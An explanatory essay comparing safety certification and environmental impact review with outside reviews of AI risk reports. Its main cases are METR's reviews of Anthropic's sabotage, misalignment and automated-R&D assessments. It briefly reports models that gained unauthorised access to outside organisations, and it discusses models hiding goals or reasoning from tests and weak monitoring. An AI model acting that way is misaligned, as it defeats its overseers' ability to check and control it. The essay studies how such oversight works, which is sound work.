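In the later figures, the certified workplaces had 36 percent fewer injuries than the other group, but they already had 20 percent fewer before certification. Injuries in the other group fell by 10 percent without certification, so the certified group's injuries would probably have fallen from 400 to 360 anyway. They fell to 288, so the estimated effect of certification is a 20 percent reduction from 360.

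The method assumes that both groups would have changed at the same rate without certification. But a company may hire a new safety director who both gets it certified and reduces injuries in ways that have nothing to do with the certificate. Employers also report their own injuries, so certified workplaces might just become better at keeping cases off the record. Still, 20 percent is a large reduction, and these two effects would have to account for much of it before certification looked useless.

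Other evidence on safety standards is mixed but mostly points the same way. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) followed 211 listed US manufacturers and found that safety, sales growth, productivity and profitability improved after certification. The gains were larger in companies with complex operations where a fault in one part can spread quickly to others. In a study of three Iranian companies, safety improved after certification at only one, but the sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

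*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, were far less likely to go out of business than matched companies that didn't. The surviving adopters also grew faster and paid higher wages, and their injury rates fell slightly, though their total injury costs didn't. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but companies that expect to do well have more reason to pay for certification, which may explain some of the differences. None of these outcomes measures whether the companies' products improved.

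The results for pollution are less consistent. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) call ISO 14001 a programme with a "weak sword" because its monitoring and penalties are weak. Even so, they found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, in a sample of over 3,000 US facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. The difference remained after they allowed for the facilities' earlier emissions and for the possibility that cleaner facilities choose to certify. Their *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, which covers about 3,700 US facilities, found that certified facilities also complied better with government regulations than uncertified ones. Because the same researchers studied similar facilities both times, the two results are not fully independent.

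Several other studies found no relationship between ISO 14001 and environmental performance. Nemati, Zheng and Hu list four of them in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* and suggest that the average may hide large differences between firms. Some heavy polluters may certify to reduce public pressure and government inspections, in which case certification might not reduce their emissions, which could even rise. In their own study of US transport equipment manufacturers, they concluded that encouraging certification might help reduce toxic releases at large firms.

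These studies suggest that certification somewhat improves the average organisation, at least on workplace safety, but buyers can't rely on it to identify bad organisations. This is a problem for AI, because one careless developer with a powerful model could do more harm than many slightly improved developers prevent.

Injuries and emissions also happen often enough for researchers to count them, unlike the disasters that AI risk assessments are meant to prevent. So the favourable results probably apply better to an AI company's frequent problems, such as service failures or privacy complaints, than to its judgement about rare disasters.

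### What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit would miss

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to organisations that develop or use AI. It requires an AI policy, a process for assessing and treating risks, and an assessment of how the organisation's AI systems could affect people and society. An annex lists controls on matters such as data, testing, documentation and suppliers, and the organisation decides which it needs but must justify leaving any out. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers, including knowledge of AI.

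Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer with the flawed virology test, applies for a certificate:

| Part of Larkfield's work | What the auditor would look at | What would probably go untested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | A written method, a list of risks, an owner for each | Whether the list leaves out the worst risk |
| Virology test | A test plan, dated results, a sign-off | Whether 52 percent reflects the model's real ability |
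| Release threshold | A documented limit, approved before the release | Whether a model below the limit is safe |
| Safeguards | A procedure for testing filters and fixing faults | Whether a skilled attacker could get past them |
| Incidents | A log, assigned actions, evidence that staff closed them | Whether staff noticed every incident or found the real cause |

Larkfield's procedure requires staff to score a refusal as a wrong answer. Larkfield passes the audit because the auditor sees that they did so, and better records make this easier to confirm.

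An expert auditor could go further and question the scoring, because the standard calls for a risk-assessment process that can produce valid results. But the auditor would need to know why refusals matter in a test of dangerous abilities, and would have to look at individual answers during a visit that also covers staff training, suppliers and management meetings. The standard doesn't require the auditor to run the model.

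A certificate may leave out research models that only the company's own staff use, so anyone relying on it should read its scope statement first.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and in July 2026 it admitted that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. These facts are compatible, because an auditor might check that a developer has a procedure for isolating its test environments but would not normally try to break out of one.

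A certificate is a reasonable place for a verifier to start, because it suggests that the logs, version records and named decision-makers needed for a deeper check will be there. Skipping the deeper check because an organisation is certified would be a mistake.

### Where the EU's standard stands

The EU has written its own quality-management standard for AI, EN 18286, to help providers meet Article 17 of the AI Act. That article requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to have a quality-management system. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes the October 2025 draft as turning the article into controls on governance, documentation and evidence that organisations can implement and audit.

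The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version of EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A provider that follows a listed standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities initially assume it meets the requirements the standard covers. EN 18286 covers only how the provider manages its work, and companion standards on matters such as risk management and cybersecurity are unfinished, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything". According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April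 and August 2025, and EN 18286 was the only harmonised AI Act standard in the Journal at the time of the update.

Following EN 18286 also doesn't necessarily involve an outside audit. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products such as medical devices, the Act lets providers assess their own conformity.

The standard does even less for the general-purpose models that Article 55 covers. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard for them and instead pointed providers to the Code of Practice, which doesn't carry a presumption of conformity. If the Commission requests a standard, the drafters will have to decide whether "state of the art" testing means a documented procedure or a test that a competent outsider would accept. Outsiders may struggle to follow that decision. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development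 of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

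## What happened when environmental impact statements were reviewed for quality?

Environmental law faced this problem before AI law existed. Since 1970, US agencies have had to describe the harm a project might do before they approve it, and many countries have copied this requirement. An environmental impact statement predicts what a road, mine or pipeline would do to its surroundings and compares it with the alternatives. Courts, agencies and academics have tried to judge the quality of these statements, and a few researchers checked years later whether the predictions had come true.

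### A duty to look before acting

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies to major federal actions that would significantly affect the environment, including permits for private companies. The responsible agency must write an environmental impact statement describing the likely effects, the unavoidable harms, the alternatives, and any resources the project would permanently use up. It publishes a draft, invites comments, and responds to them in the final version.

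In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court decided what the law requires when an environmental impact statement predicts serious damage. The Forest Service had approved a ski resort on Sandy Butte, an undeveloped mountain in Washington State. Its statement compared five options, the largest with 16 lifts, and predicted that 31 local species would decline. It also predicted that wood smoke would push the valley's air below state standards unless somebody acted, but most of the remedies were up to the county and existed only in outline. Opponents argued that the agency needed a complete plan for limiting the damage.

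The Court unanimously disagreed. An agency has to discuss such measures in reasonable detail, but NEPA doesn't oblige it to adopt them, so the duty is procedural in the terms used for AI laws. The Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the entire mule deer herd, because the act prohibits "uninformed" decisions, not "unwise" ones.

The Court also held that agencies didn't have to analyse the worst case when information was missing. A regulation had required that analysis until 1986, when the government replaced it with a duty to summarise the credible evidence and evaluate it by generally accepted methods. AI regulators face a similar choice. People can invent worst cases without limit, but accepted methods may be of little use for assessing a disaster that has never happened.

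### How courts test a statement

Opponents of a project can sue, and a judge then decides whether the agency acted arbitrarily. The judge checks whether the agency took a "hard look" at the effects, considered reasonable alternatives, responded to serious criticism and explained its conclusion, but works from the agency's own records and doesn't redo the science. This tests quality, but the standard isn't demanding. The magistrate who first heard the ski resort case thought a mere list of remedies was generally inadequate, and passed the statement because it contained more than a list, though "not much more".

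The Supreme Court made the test easier to pass in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The case concerned an 88-mile railway for carrying crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The railway's impact statement ran to more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court rejected it for not looking closely enough at the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. Judges must now defer to agencies on a statement's scope, alternatives and level of detail, as long as the agency's choices fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness" (quoted in Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA*). The majority added that a flawed statement doesn't invalidate the approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have decided differently without the flaw.

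Lawyers disagree about how much the decision changed. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standard, modified it or announced a new one. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* points out that even before this decision, the Supreme Court had never ruled for a NEPA challenger. The Cato piece welcomes the decision because, in its view, lower courts had enforced the procedure so strictly that it became a substantive barrier to building.

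Larkfield explains the 52 percent in its virus assessment clearly enough that a judge applying the new standard might well accept it, unless an opponent had already found the refusals. Unlike a judge reading a file, the AI Office can test the model itself under the AI Act.

### Three ways to grade a statement

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) comments on other agencies' drafts, and until 2018 it also graded them. Under its *Environmental Impact Statement Rating System Criteria*, the EPA gave the project a letter rating, from LO (lack of objections) through EC (concerns) and EO (objections) to EU (environmentally unsatisfactory). It gave the document a number (1 for adequate, 2 for insufficient information and 3 for inadequate). A draft could get EU-1 if it adequately described a project that the EPA thought must not go ahead as proposed. A 3 meant that the agency should revise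 the draft and reopen it for public comment.

Keeping the two grades separate was a good idea that AI risk reports could also use. Readers need to know whether a model looks dangerous and, separately, whether the report is good enough to support that judgment.

EPA dropped the grades in a memo of 22 October 2018 but kept commenting on drafts. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN and Save EPA Oppose Ending NEPA Rating System Without Public Review* said the memo was meant to avoid confusion and inconsistency, and argued that ending the system would cause both. NRDC's *EPA Clouds Transparency for Environmental Impact Statements* (2018) defended the grades as simple and useful to the press and public. A journalist can report a grade such as EU-3 in one line without having to read a long comment letter.

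British researchers built a more detailed system, described in *Reviewing the Quality of Environmental Statements and Environmental Appraisals* (Lee, Colley and colleagues, 1999). It has 52 criteria, grouped into 17 categories and four areas: describing the project and its setting, identifying and evaluating impacts, alternatives and mitigation, and communication. Reviewers grade each criterion from A (well performed) to F (very unsatisfactory), with C the lowest passing grade. They then use judgement to grade the categories, the areas and finally the whole statement. Two people review each statement separately, then try to resolve their differences. A 50-page statement takes about three hours to review, and the reviewers needn't be specialists.

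In the Netherlands, experts review environmental impact reports through the Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment, an independent body set up in 1987. The commission doesn't write the reports or take part in the decisions. For each case, its secretariat assembles a group of suitable experts (Laeven, 2012, *EIA/SEA quality review in the Netherlands*). The group checks whether the report contains the information the decision requires, and its advice isn't binding. The commission also advises on what a report should cover before anyone writes it, when changes are easy to make. It gave this advice 50 times in 2023, and each time recommended investigating more than the authority had planned (Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment, *Annual report 2023*).

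### One Lee and Colley grade, worked through

Suppose two reviewers grade a statement for an invented quarry. The main worry is noise in a nearby village. They begin with the three criteria for predicting the size of an impact:

- Data: B. The developer measured existing noise carefully but missed the weekends.
- Method: E. The noise model assumes flat, open ground, and the statement's own map puts the village in a narrow valley.
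- Precision: A. The forecast is 48 decibels, with a range of two either way.

If A counts as 1 and F as 6, these grades average 2.7, which would round to a C. But Lee and colleagues tell reviewers not to average grades, and chose letters instead of numbers partly to discourage it. The reviewers give the category an E because a precise forecast is useless if it comes from the wrong model.

One reviewer had originally given the method a C because the model is widely used. When the two compared notes, the other pointed to the map.

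They then grade the rest of the area on impacts:

| Category | Grade | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defining impacts | B | Wide coverage, but little on accidents |
| Identifying impacts | B | A systematic checklist, briefly explained |
| Choosing what to study | A | The developer consulted villagers and concentrated on noise |
| Predicting size | E | The wrong noise model |
| Judging significance | C | The right national noise limits, but no contrary opinions |

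The average, 2.6, is again a passing grade, but the reviewers give the area a D (just unsatisfactory) because noise was the impact that mattered most. The other three areas get B, C and A. The reviewers also give the whole statement a D and write a short explanation.

The package includes a separate check on whether a statement meets the legal minimum. This check uses about 20 of the 52 criteria, including the one for data but not the one for the prediction method. The quarry's statement could therefore meet the legal minimum even if its forecast were not credible.

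The reviewers caught this mistake because the evidence was in the document. Lee and colleagues intend reviewers to spot weaknesses, omissions and concealment that a specialist can follow up, not to refute a statement's findings or replace them with their own. If the developer had left out the model's assumptions, the reviewers could have marked the statement down for the omission but wouldn't have known that the forecast was wrong.

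### What the graders found

Early statements were often poor. Lee and colleagues report that two thirds of a sample of British statements from 1988 and 1989, just after the EU's rules took effect, were unsatisfactory. By 1990–91 the share had fallen to about two fifths. A European Commission study of samples from eight EU countries found that the share rated satisfactory rose from 50 percent in 1990–91 to 71 percent in 1994–96.

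The main reform of the EU directive came later, with a deadline of March 1999, so it can't explain this improvement. Lee and colleagues credit better guidance, training and experience. That is encouraging for AI, where developers and regulators are still new to risk assessment. But the samples differed in size between countries, and experience doesn't always help. Reviewers who graded 19 Nigerian oil and gas statements with an adapted version of the package found no evidence that those from 2004 to 2008 were better than the earlier ones.

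Reviews repeatedly found that developers were fairly good at describing a project and presenting results, but worse at deciding which impacts to study, predicting their size and judging how much they mattered. Developers often assessed alternatives poorly because they had started the assessment too late to change the plan. A reviewer who graded mainly on presentation would have missed most of these problems.

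The Dutch results look much worse:

| Year | Reports with important gaps | Revised reports that were then complete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 70% | 80% |
| 2023 | 58 of 64 (91%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| 2025 | 62 of 68 (91%) | 3 of 17 (18%) |

The 2017 figures come from *Advisory reports in the Netherlands*, by the Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment (Commissie mer in Dutch), and the 2025 figures come from the commission's *2025 Jaarverslag* (2026). In 2024, 8 of 25 revised reports were complete, according to its *Jaarverslag 2024* (2026).

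The pass rate depends heavily on how strict the grading standard is, so the Dutch results don't show that Dutch reports are worse than those elsewhere in Europe. The Dutch commission counts a report as incomplete if any essential information is missing, while a Lee and Colley C allows for omissions. At the high end, reviewers using a version of the British package found 92 percent of 24 reports on developments in South African national parks satisfactory.

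The apparent decline since 2017 is also hard to interpret, because the commission doesn't see a random sample and the mix of projects changes from year to year. The low success rate of revised reports is more worrying, since their authors already had a list of what was missing.

Charging for reviews probably reduced their number. The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment introduced fees that covered its costs in mid-2014. Its Dutch advisory work fell by 40 percent that year, a drop that its *Annual report 2014* attributes partly to the weak economy. According to its *Annual report 2015*, the number of reports fell by about another 25 percent the next year, after the law had made fewer reviews mandatory. In 2018 the number of advisory reports for municipalities dropped from 102 to 68. Consultants found that high fees had deterred many municipalities, according to the commission's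 *Fewer advisory reports*. Small towns, which found the fees hardest to pay, probably also had the least expertise of their own.

### Did the forecasts come true?

Grading an impact statement can't establish whether its forecasts were right. The political scientist Paul Culhane compared 239 forecasts from 29 US statements with the projects' actual effects. Only 30 percent were clearly close to the outcome, and almost as many counted as accurate mainly because they were so vague. Almost any increase in traffic, for example, would confirm a forecast of "some increase in traffic". Few forecasts were plainly wrong, and even fewer impacts came as a surprise, so the statements usually identified the right issues but were often vague about what would happen.

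In Australia, Ralf Buckley examined only testable numerical forecasts and scored each by the ratio between the predicted and actual impact, so a forecast that was off by a factor of two in either direction scored 50 percent. The average score in the 1991 results was 44 percent. Forecasts averaged 33 percent when the impact was more severe than predicted and 53 percent otherwise. When developers underestimated the harm, the actual impact was roughly three times the forecast.

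Culhane's 30 percent is a share of forecasts and Buckley's 44 percent is an average score, so the two figures don't show that Australian forecasts were better. Both also depend on which projects left usable records. Buckley found adequate monitoring data for only about 3 percent of up to 1,000 Australian statements. Companies that monitor their impacts may be more careful when they predict them.

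Anyone who wants to check AI developers' forecasts in this way will need records from after release as well as testable predictions.

### Why statements got so long

The ski resort's statement had almost 150 pages and 12 appendices. Federal guidelines from 1978 said that a final statement should normally have fewer than 150 pages, or 300 for an unusually complex project. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees NEPA, later found that final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447. Statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took 4.5 years on average, with a median of 3.5.

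Most agencies don't track what their environmental impact statements cost. The Department of Energy does, and the Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that the department had paid contractors a median of $1.4 million per statement over the previous decade. The average was $6.6 million because a few statements cost much more, up to $85 million. These figures exclude the time of the department's own staff.

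Fear of lawsuits explains some of the length. If an agency could leave out 30 minor topics, and each omission carried an independent 1 percent chance of losing in court, the chance of losing over at least one would be 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26 percent. An official who may have to defend the statement will include all 30, even if none of them would affect the decision. Agencies won about 80 percent of the NEPA appeals decided between 2013 and 2022, according to the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permitting. But those cases took an average of 4.2 years from approval to final ruling, which gives agencies a reason to avoid even lawsuits they would win.

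There is little sign that the extra pages improved the statements. The Uinta Basin statement ran to 3,600 pages, and the appeals court still found it incomplete. A longer statement can contain more good analysis, but it also makes a weak forecast easier to hide, and fewer people will read it all. Lawsuits explain only part of the delay. Agencies also wait for other permits, field surveys, and developers who change their plans, and many agencies are short of staff.

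In 2023 Congress wrote page limits and deadlines into the act itself. A statement may have up to 150 pages, or 300 if the project is extraordinarily complex, and the agency has two years to finish it. A developer can go to court if the agency misses the deadline. Citations and appendices don't count towards the page limit, so an agency can comply by moving material into appendices.

In 2025, President Trump ordered the Council to propose withdrawing its government-wide NEPA regulations, and it removed them that April. Agencies then wrote or revised their own procedures. For some energy projects, the Interior Department adopted an emergency procedure meant to produce a full statement in about 28 days. A budget law in July let developers pay 125 percent of a statement's expected cost to get it within a year. Conscientious officials may still write good statements, but these changes and *Seven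 County* leave agencies less time to prepare them and courts less power to reject poor ones.

### Did the statements change any projects?

Defenders of NEPA argue that its main benefit is better projects, which neither grades nor accuracy scores measure. James Watkins, the energy secretary under the first President Bush, told Congress in 1992 that the process had kept the government from rushing into the wrong technology for a new reactor to make tritium, a material for nuclear weapons. John Ruple and Mark Capone (2016) compared the original proposals for oil and gas projects in the western United States with the versions the government approved, and found that the approved versions would generally do less damage.

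That is decent evidence that projects changed during the process, but not that the statements caused all the change. A developer who expects the government to ask for cuts may start with an inflated proposal, and other environmental laws apply at the same time. The reductions are also forecasts. Ortolano and Shepard (1995) describe a more basic criticism, that treating an assessment as neutral information for choosing the best project ignores politics, because an agency may already have decided what it wants.

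Even then, publishing the harms gives opponents information they can use. On Sandy Butte, the regional forester told staff to pursue measures to protect the air and the deer, and federal, state and county bodies signed an agreement on them, although the Supreme Court later held that NEPA didn't require such assurances. The resort was never built. The statement was one of several reasons, and it's hard to say how much it contributed. Researchers have even less evidence when an agency drops a bad idea early because it would look terrible in a statement, since no draft appears.

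## What have outside reviewers found in real AI assessments?

Nobody has graded AI risk reports on a scale close to the Dutch commission's. The fullest public record probably comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced models. It published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. METR agreed every time that the risk was low, but it was often much less satisfied with the evidence, and in May 2026 it said outright that a report didn't support its own conclusion.

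### Two reviews of sabotage risk

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for duties that Anthropic's own safety policy might later impose. They looked at sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk from the Claude models then in use was very low but not fully negligible. They argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

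For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR went beyond the public text and read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and samples of test data. It also asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each item on a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on.

In one answer, Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Training that pushes a model to write acceptable reasoning may make that reasoning look more innocent than it is. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and revised parts of the report. It found that the pressure may not have been negligible, which nobody could have caught by reading the public version.

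Other checks were limited. METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the checklist answers, to find out whether they would give the same ones, but it had done only one interview by the time it published. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had fixed many of the problems. Some of the remaining issues were about evidence that had little bearing on the claim it was meant to support. For example, Anthropic cited how easily users could trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign that the model couldn't carry out complicated plans. METR replied that this was barely any evidence, since a model can be both gullible and capable. METR also thought Anthropic was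 too sure that its tests of conduct would still work if the model recognised them as tests. It wanted the report to state which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what result would have changed the conclusion.

METR still found the evidence strong enough in total and agreed that the risk was very low.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again claimed that the risk was very low but not negligible. This time METR saw the five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR graded each claim separately for reasoning, information and whether it agreed.

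METR agreed with the overall conclusion but found significant problems in the reasoning behind three of the four main supporting claims. It was uncertain about one of these claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR knew of some fairly mild misbehaviour that those tests had missed and suspected there might be more.

Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments on how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the report stated. METR became slightly less worried about the model, but thought it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report contained mistakes nobody had caught. That seems like the right response to an error whose correction is reassuring.

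METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence that the conclusion was true, but Anthropic could not have had it on the day of release, so it can't be used to judge whether the decision to release was well founded.

### The staff survey

The March review also objected to how Anthropic had established the limits of Opus 4.6's capabilities. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. According to Anthropic's report, none of them believed that better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

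At first, though, three of them had called it likely and two had said it was already possible. After Anthropic followed up with these five, they all changed their answers to negative ones. They may have misread the question. But METR pointed out that being singled out for a follow-up might have put pressure on them, and it couldn't tell how much without a description of how the follow-up went.

Checking only the positive answers skews a survey even when there is no pressure. Suppose six of 16 people believe that the model could do the job, but two of them tick "no" by mistake, while two of the other ten tick "yes" by mistake. The first count is six, which happens to be right. If the survey team then rechecks only the "yes" answers, it corrects the two mistaken ones but not the two mistaken "no" answers, and the count drops to four.

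Even a perfectly run survey with no positive answers would have been weak evidence. If the 16 respondents were a random sample of staff, the formula for clean trials gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 17 percent on the share of staff who believed the model could do it. The whole staff could also be wrong about what the model could do. METR recommended tests that could put an upper limit on the model's abilities, and it thought such tests were still feasible.

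In May, METR reviewed a different argument, from the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR had extra non-public material for this review, along with some of what it had learned for the previous one.

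METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Much of the problem was again a staff survey, this one about employees' use of the model. METR thought the survey was poorly framed and had too few respondents and too few answer options. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to questions like these. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer.

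METR then found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The effect on the numbers was probably small. If the other 15 people in a survey of 16 all said no, the correct result would be none out of 15 instead of none out of 16, and the upper bound would rise from about 17 percent to 18. But METR called it a significant issue with how Anthropic presented the evidence, which seems fair. Somebody who skips a question may be unsure or may not want to give an unwelcome answer, so a blank shouldn't count as even a weak "no". A colleague would also catch this kind of mistake by comparing the summary with the raw answers, so readers have to wonder whether anyone did. Both this mistake and the earlier follow-up helped Anthropic's case, though two examples are too few to show a bias.

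The argument had a gap that a better survey wouldn't have fixed. Anthropic argued that the model couldn't fully automate research. But AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all the research alone, and METR thought this could contribute to the same danger.

METR said that it would likely have disagreed that the risk was very low based on the evidence in the original report alone. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a key field. So this assessment was done poorly but probably reached the correct conclusion, as Larkfield's might have if its virus-growing customers had lacked the manual skills. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to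 make, still found the support inadequate.

METR judged that the risk was very low but that the report was inadequate, much as the EPA used to grade a project and its impact statement separately. A reviewer allowed only one verdict would have had to choose between the two. However, someone writing a press release could still quote only the finding that the risk was very low.

### Low risk, mainly because the models were limited

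By the time of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had stronger models to account for, including Claude Mythos 5 and another that only its own staff used. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report ran to 186 pages and raised the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". (A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer didn't intend.)

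Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this part of its case on eight claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects most of its behaviour without Anthropic knowing. Four arguments support that claim, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how Anthropic trained these particular models, and the results of its behavioural tests. Anthropic judges that each argument makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

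Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they are independent. Suppose a reader starts with a 20 percent chance of hidden misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4, and each argument halves the odds. Four independent arguments lower them to 1 to 64, or about 1.5 percent. If the four are really two arguments worded differently, the odds fall only to 1 to 16, or about 6 percent. The arguments here overlap somewhat, because experience with earlier models and the tests of conduct are both reassuring only if Anthropic is able to notice misalignment. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

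METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

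That last criticism is the most serious in the series, because it means the assessment might have come out the same even if the models had been dangerous. Limited capability also becomes a weaker reason for comfort with every new model, so if the assessment's conclusion depends mostly on it, Anthropic will soon need a different argument.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one. Because of these examples, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

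The harsher language alone doesn't show that Anthropic's assessments got worse, because the same evidence provides less assurance that a stronger model is safe. In 2025 Anthropic could point out that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes, and a model like that would struggle to carry out a long and careful plan whatever its goals were. For a model without those limits, the case for safety has to rest on its goals and the safeguards around it, and nobody yet has good methods for measuring a model's goals.

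### An early warning, and a factor of two

METR's fifth review again covered automated research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still rated this risk as low, but with less confidence than before because the company's models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because a company sets an early-warning threshold below the point of danger to give itself time to prepare, and it loses some of that time if it notices a crossing months late.

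METR could read the private version of the report, which differed from the public one on an important number, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. The public version said that AI was making the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. It said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

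Although 1.97 is less than two, nobody can measure the speed of research to within 2 percent, so the evidence couldn't establish the margin below the threshold that the public wording suggested. Larkfield would make the same mistake if it reported a score of 64 as safely below its limit of 65.

### What Anthropic redacted

On the same day, 5 November, METR also published a much larger study of its own, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the speed came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The team neither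 asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. They wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Part of the evidence is a combined score from many tests, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval for that 1.9 figure is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

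Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions. METR could still share its conclusions and say where they depended on information it couldn't show. It also published a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The evidence it couldn't discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

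METR estimates that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. If the old rate of progress was 1 and the new rate is 2, an 80 percent share means Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without AI, so AI made progress about 67 percent faster than it would have been. If AI's share is only 50 percent, Anthropic would have reached 1.5 without it, and AI made progress about 33 percent faster. The public test scores would be the same in both cases. To choose between them, a reader would need to know what had been slowing the research and what removed those obstacles. Much of that information is redacted, so readers have to rely on METR's statement that it examined the question and found 80 percent more likely.

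Outsiders can't check METR's assessment with the methods METR used on Anthropic. They can't trace the figure to its data or look for a weak step in the argument, and a second team couldn't repeat the analysis without the same access. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. That may be fine for readers who already trust METR, but it gives little evidence to sceptics such as Gyges (2026), who thinks METR is too close to the company (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*).

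According to METR, Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the details were confidential and could help its competitors move faster. Brinsa, citing an Associated Press story, reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

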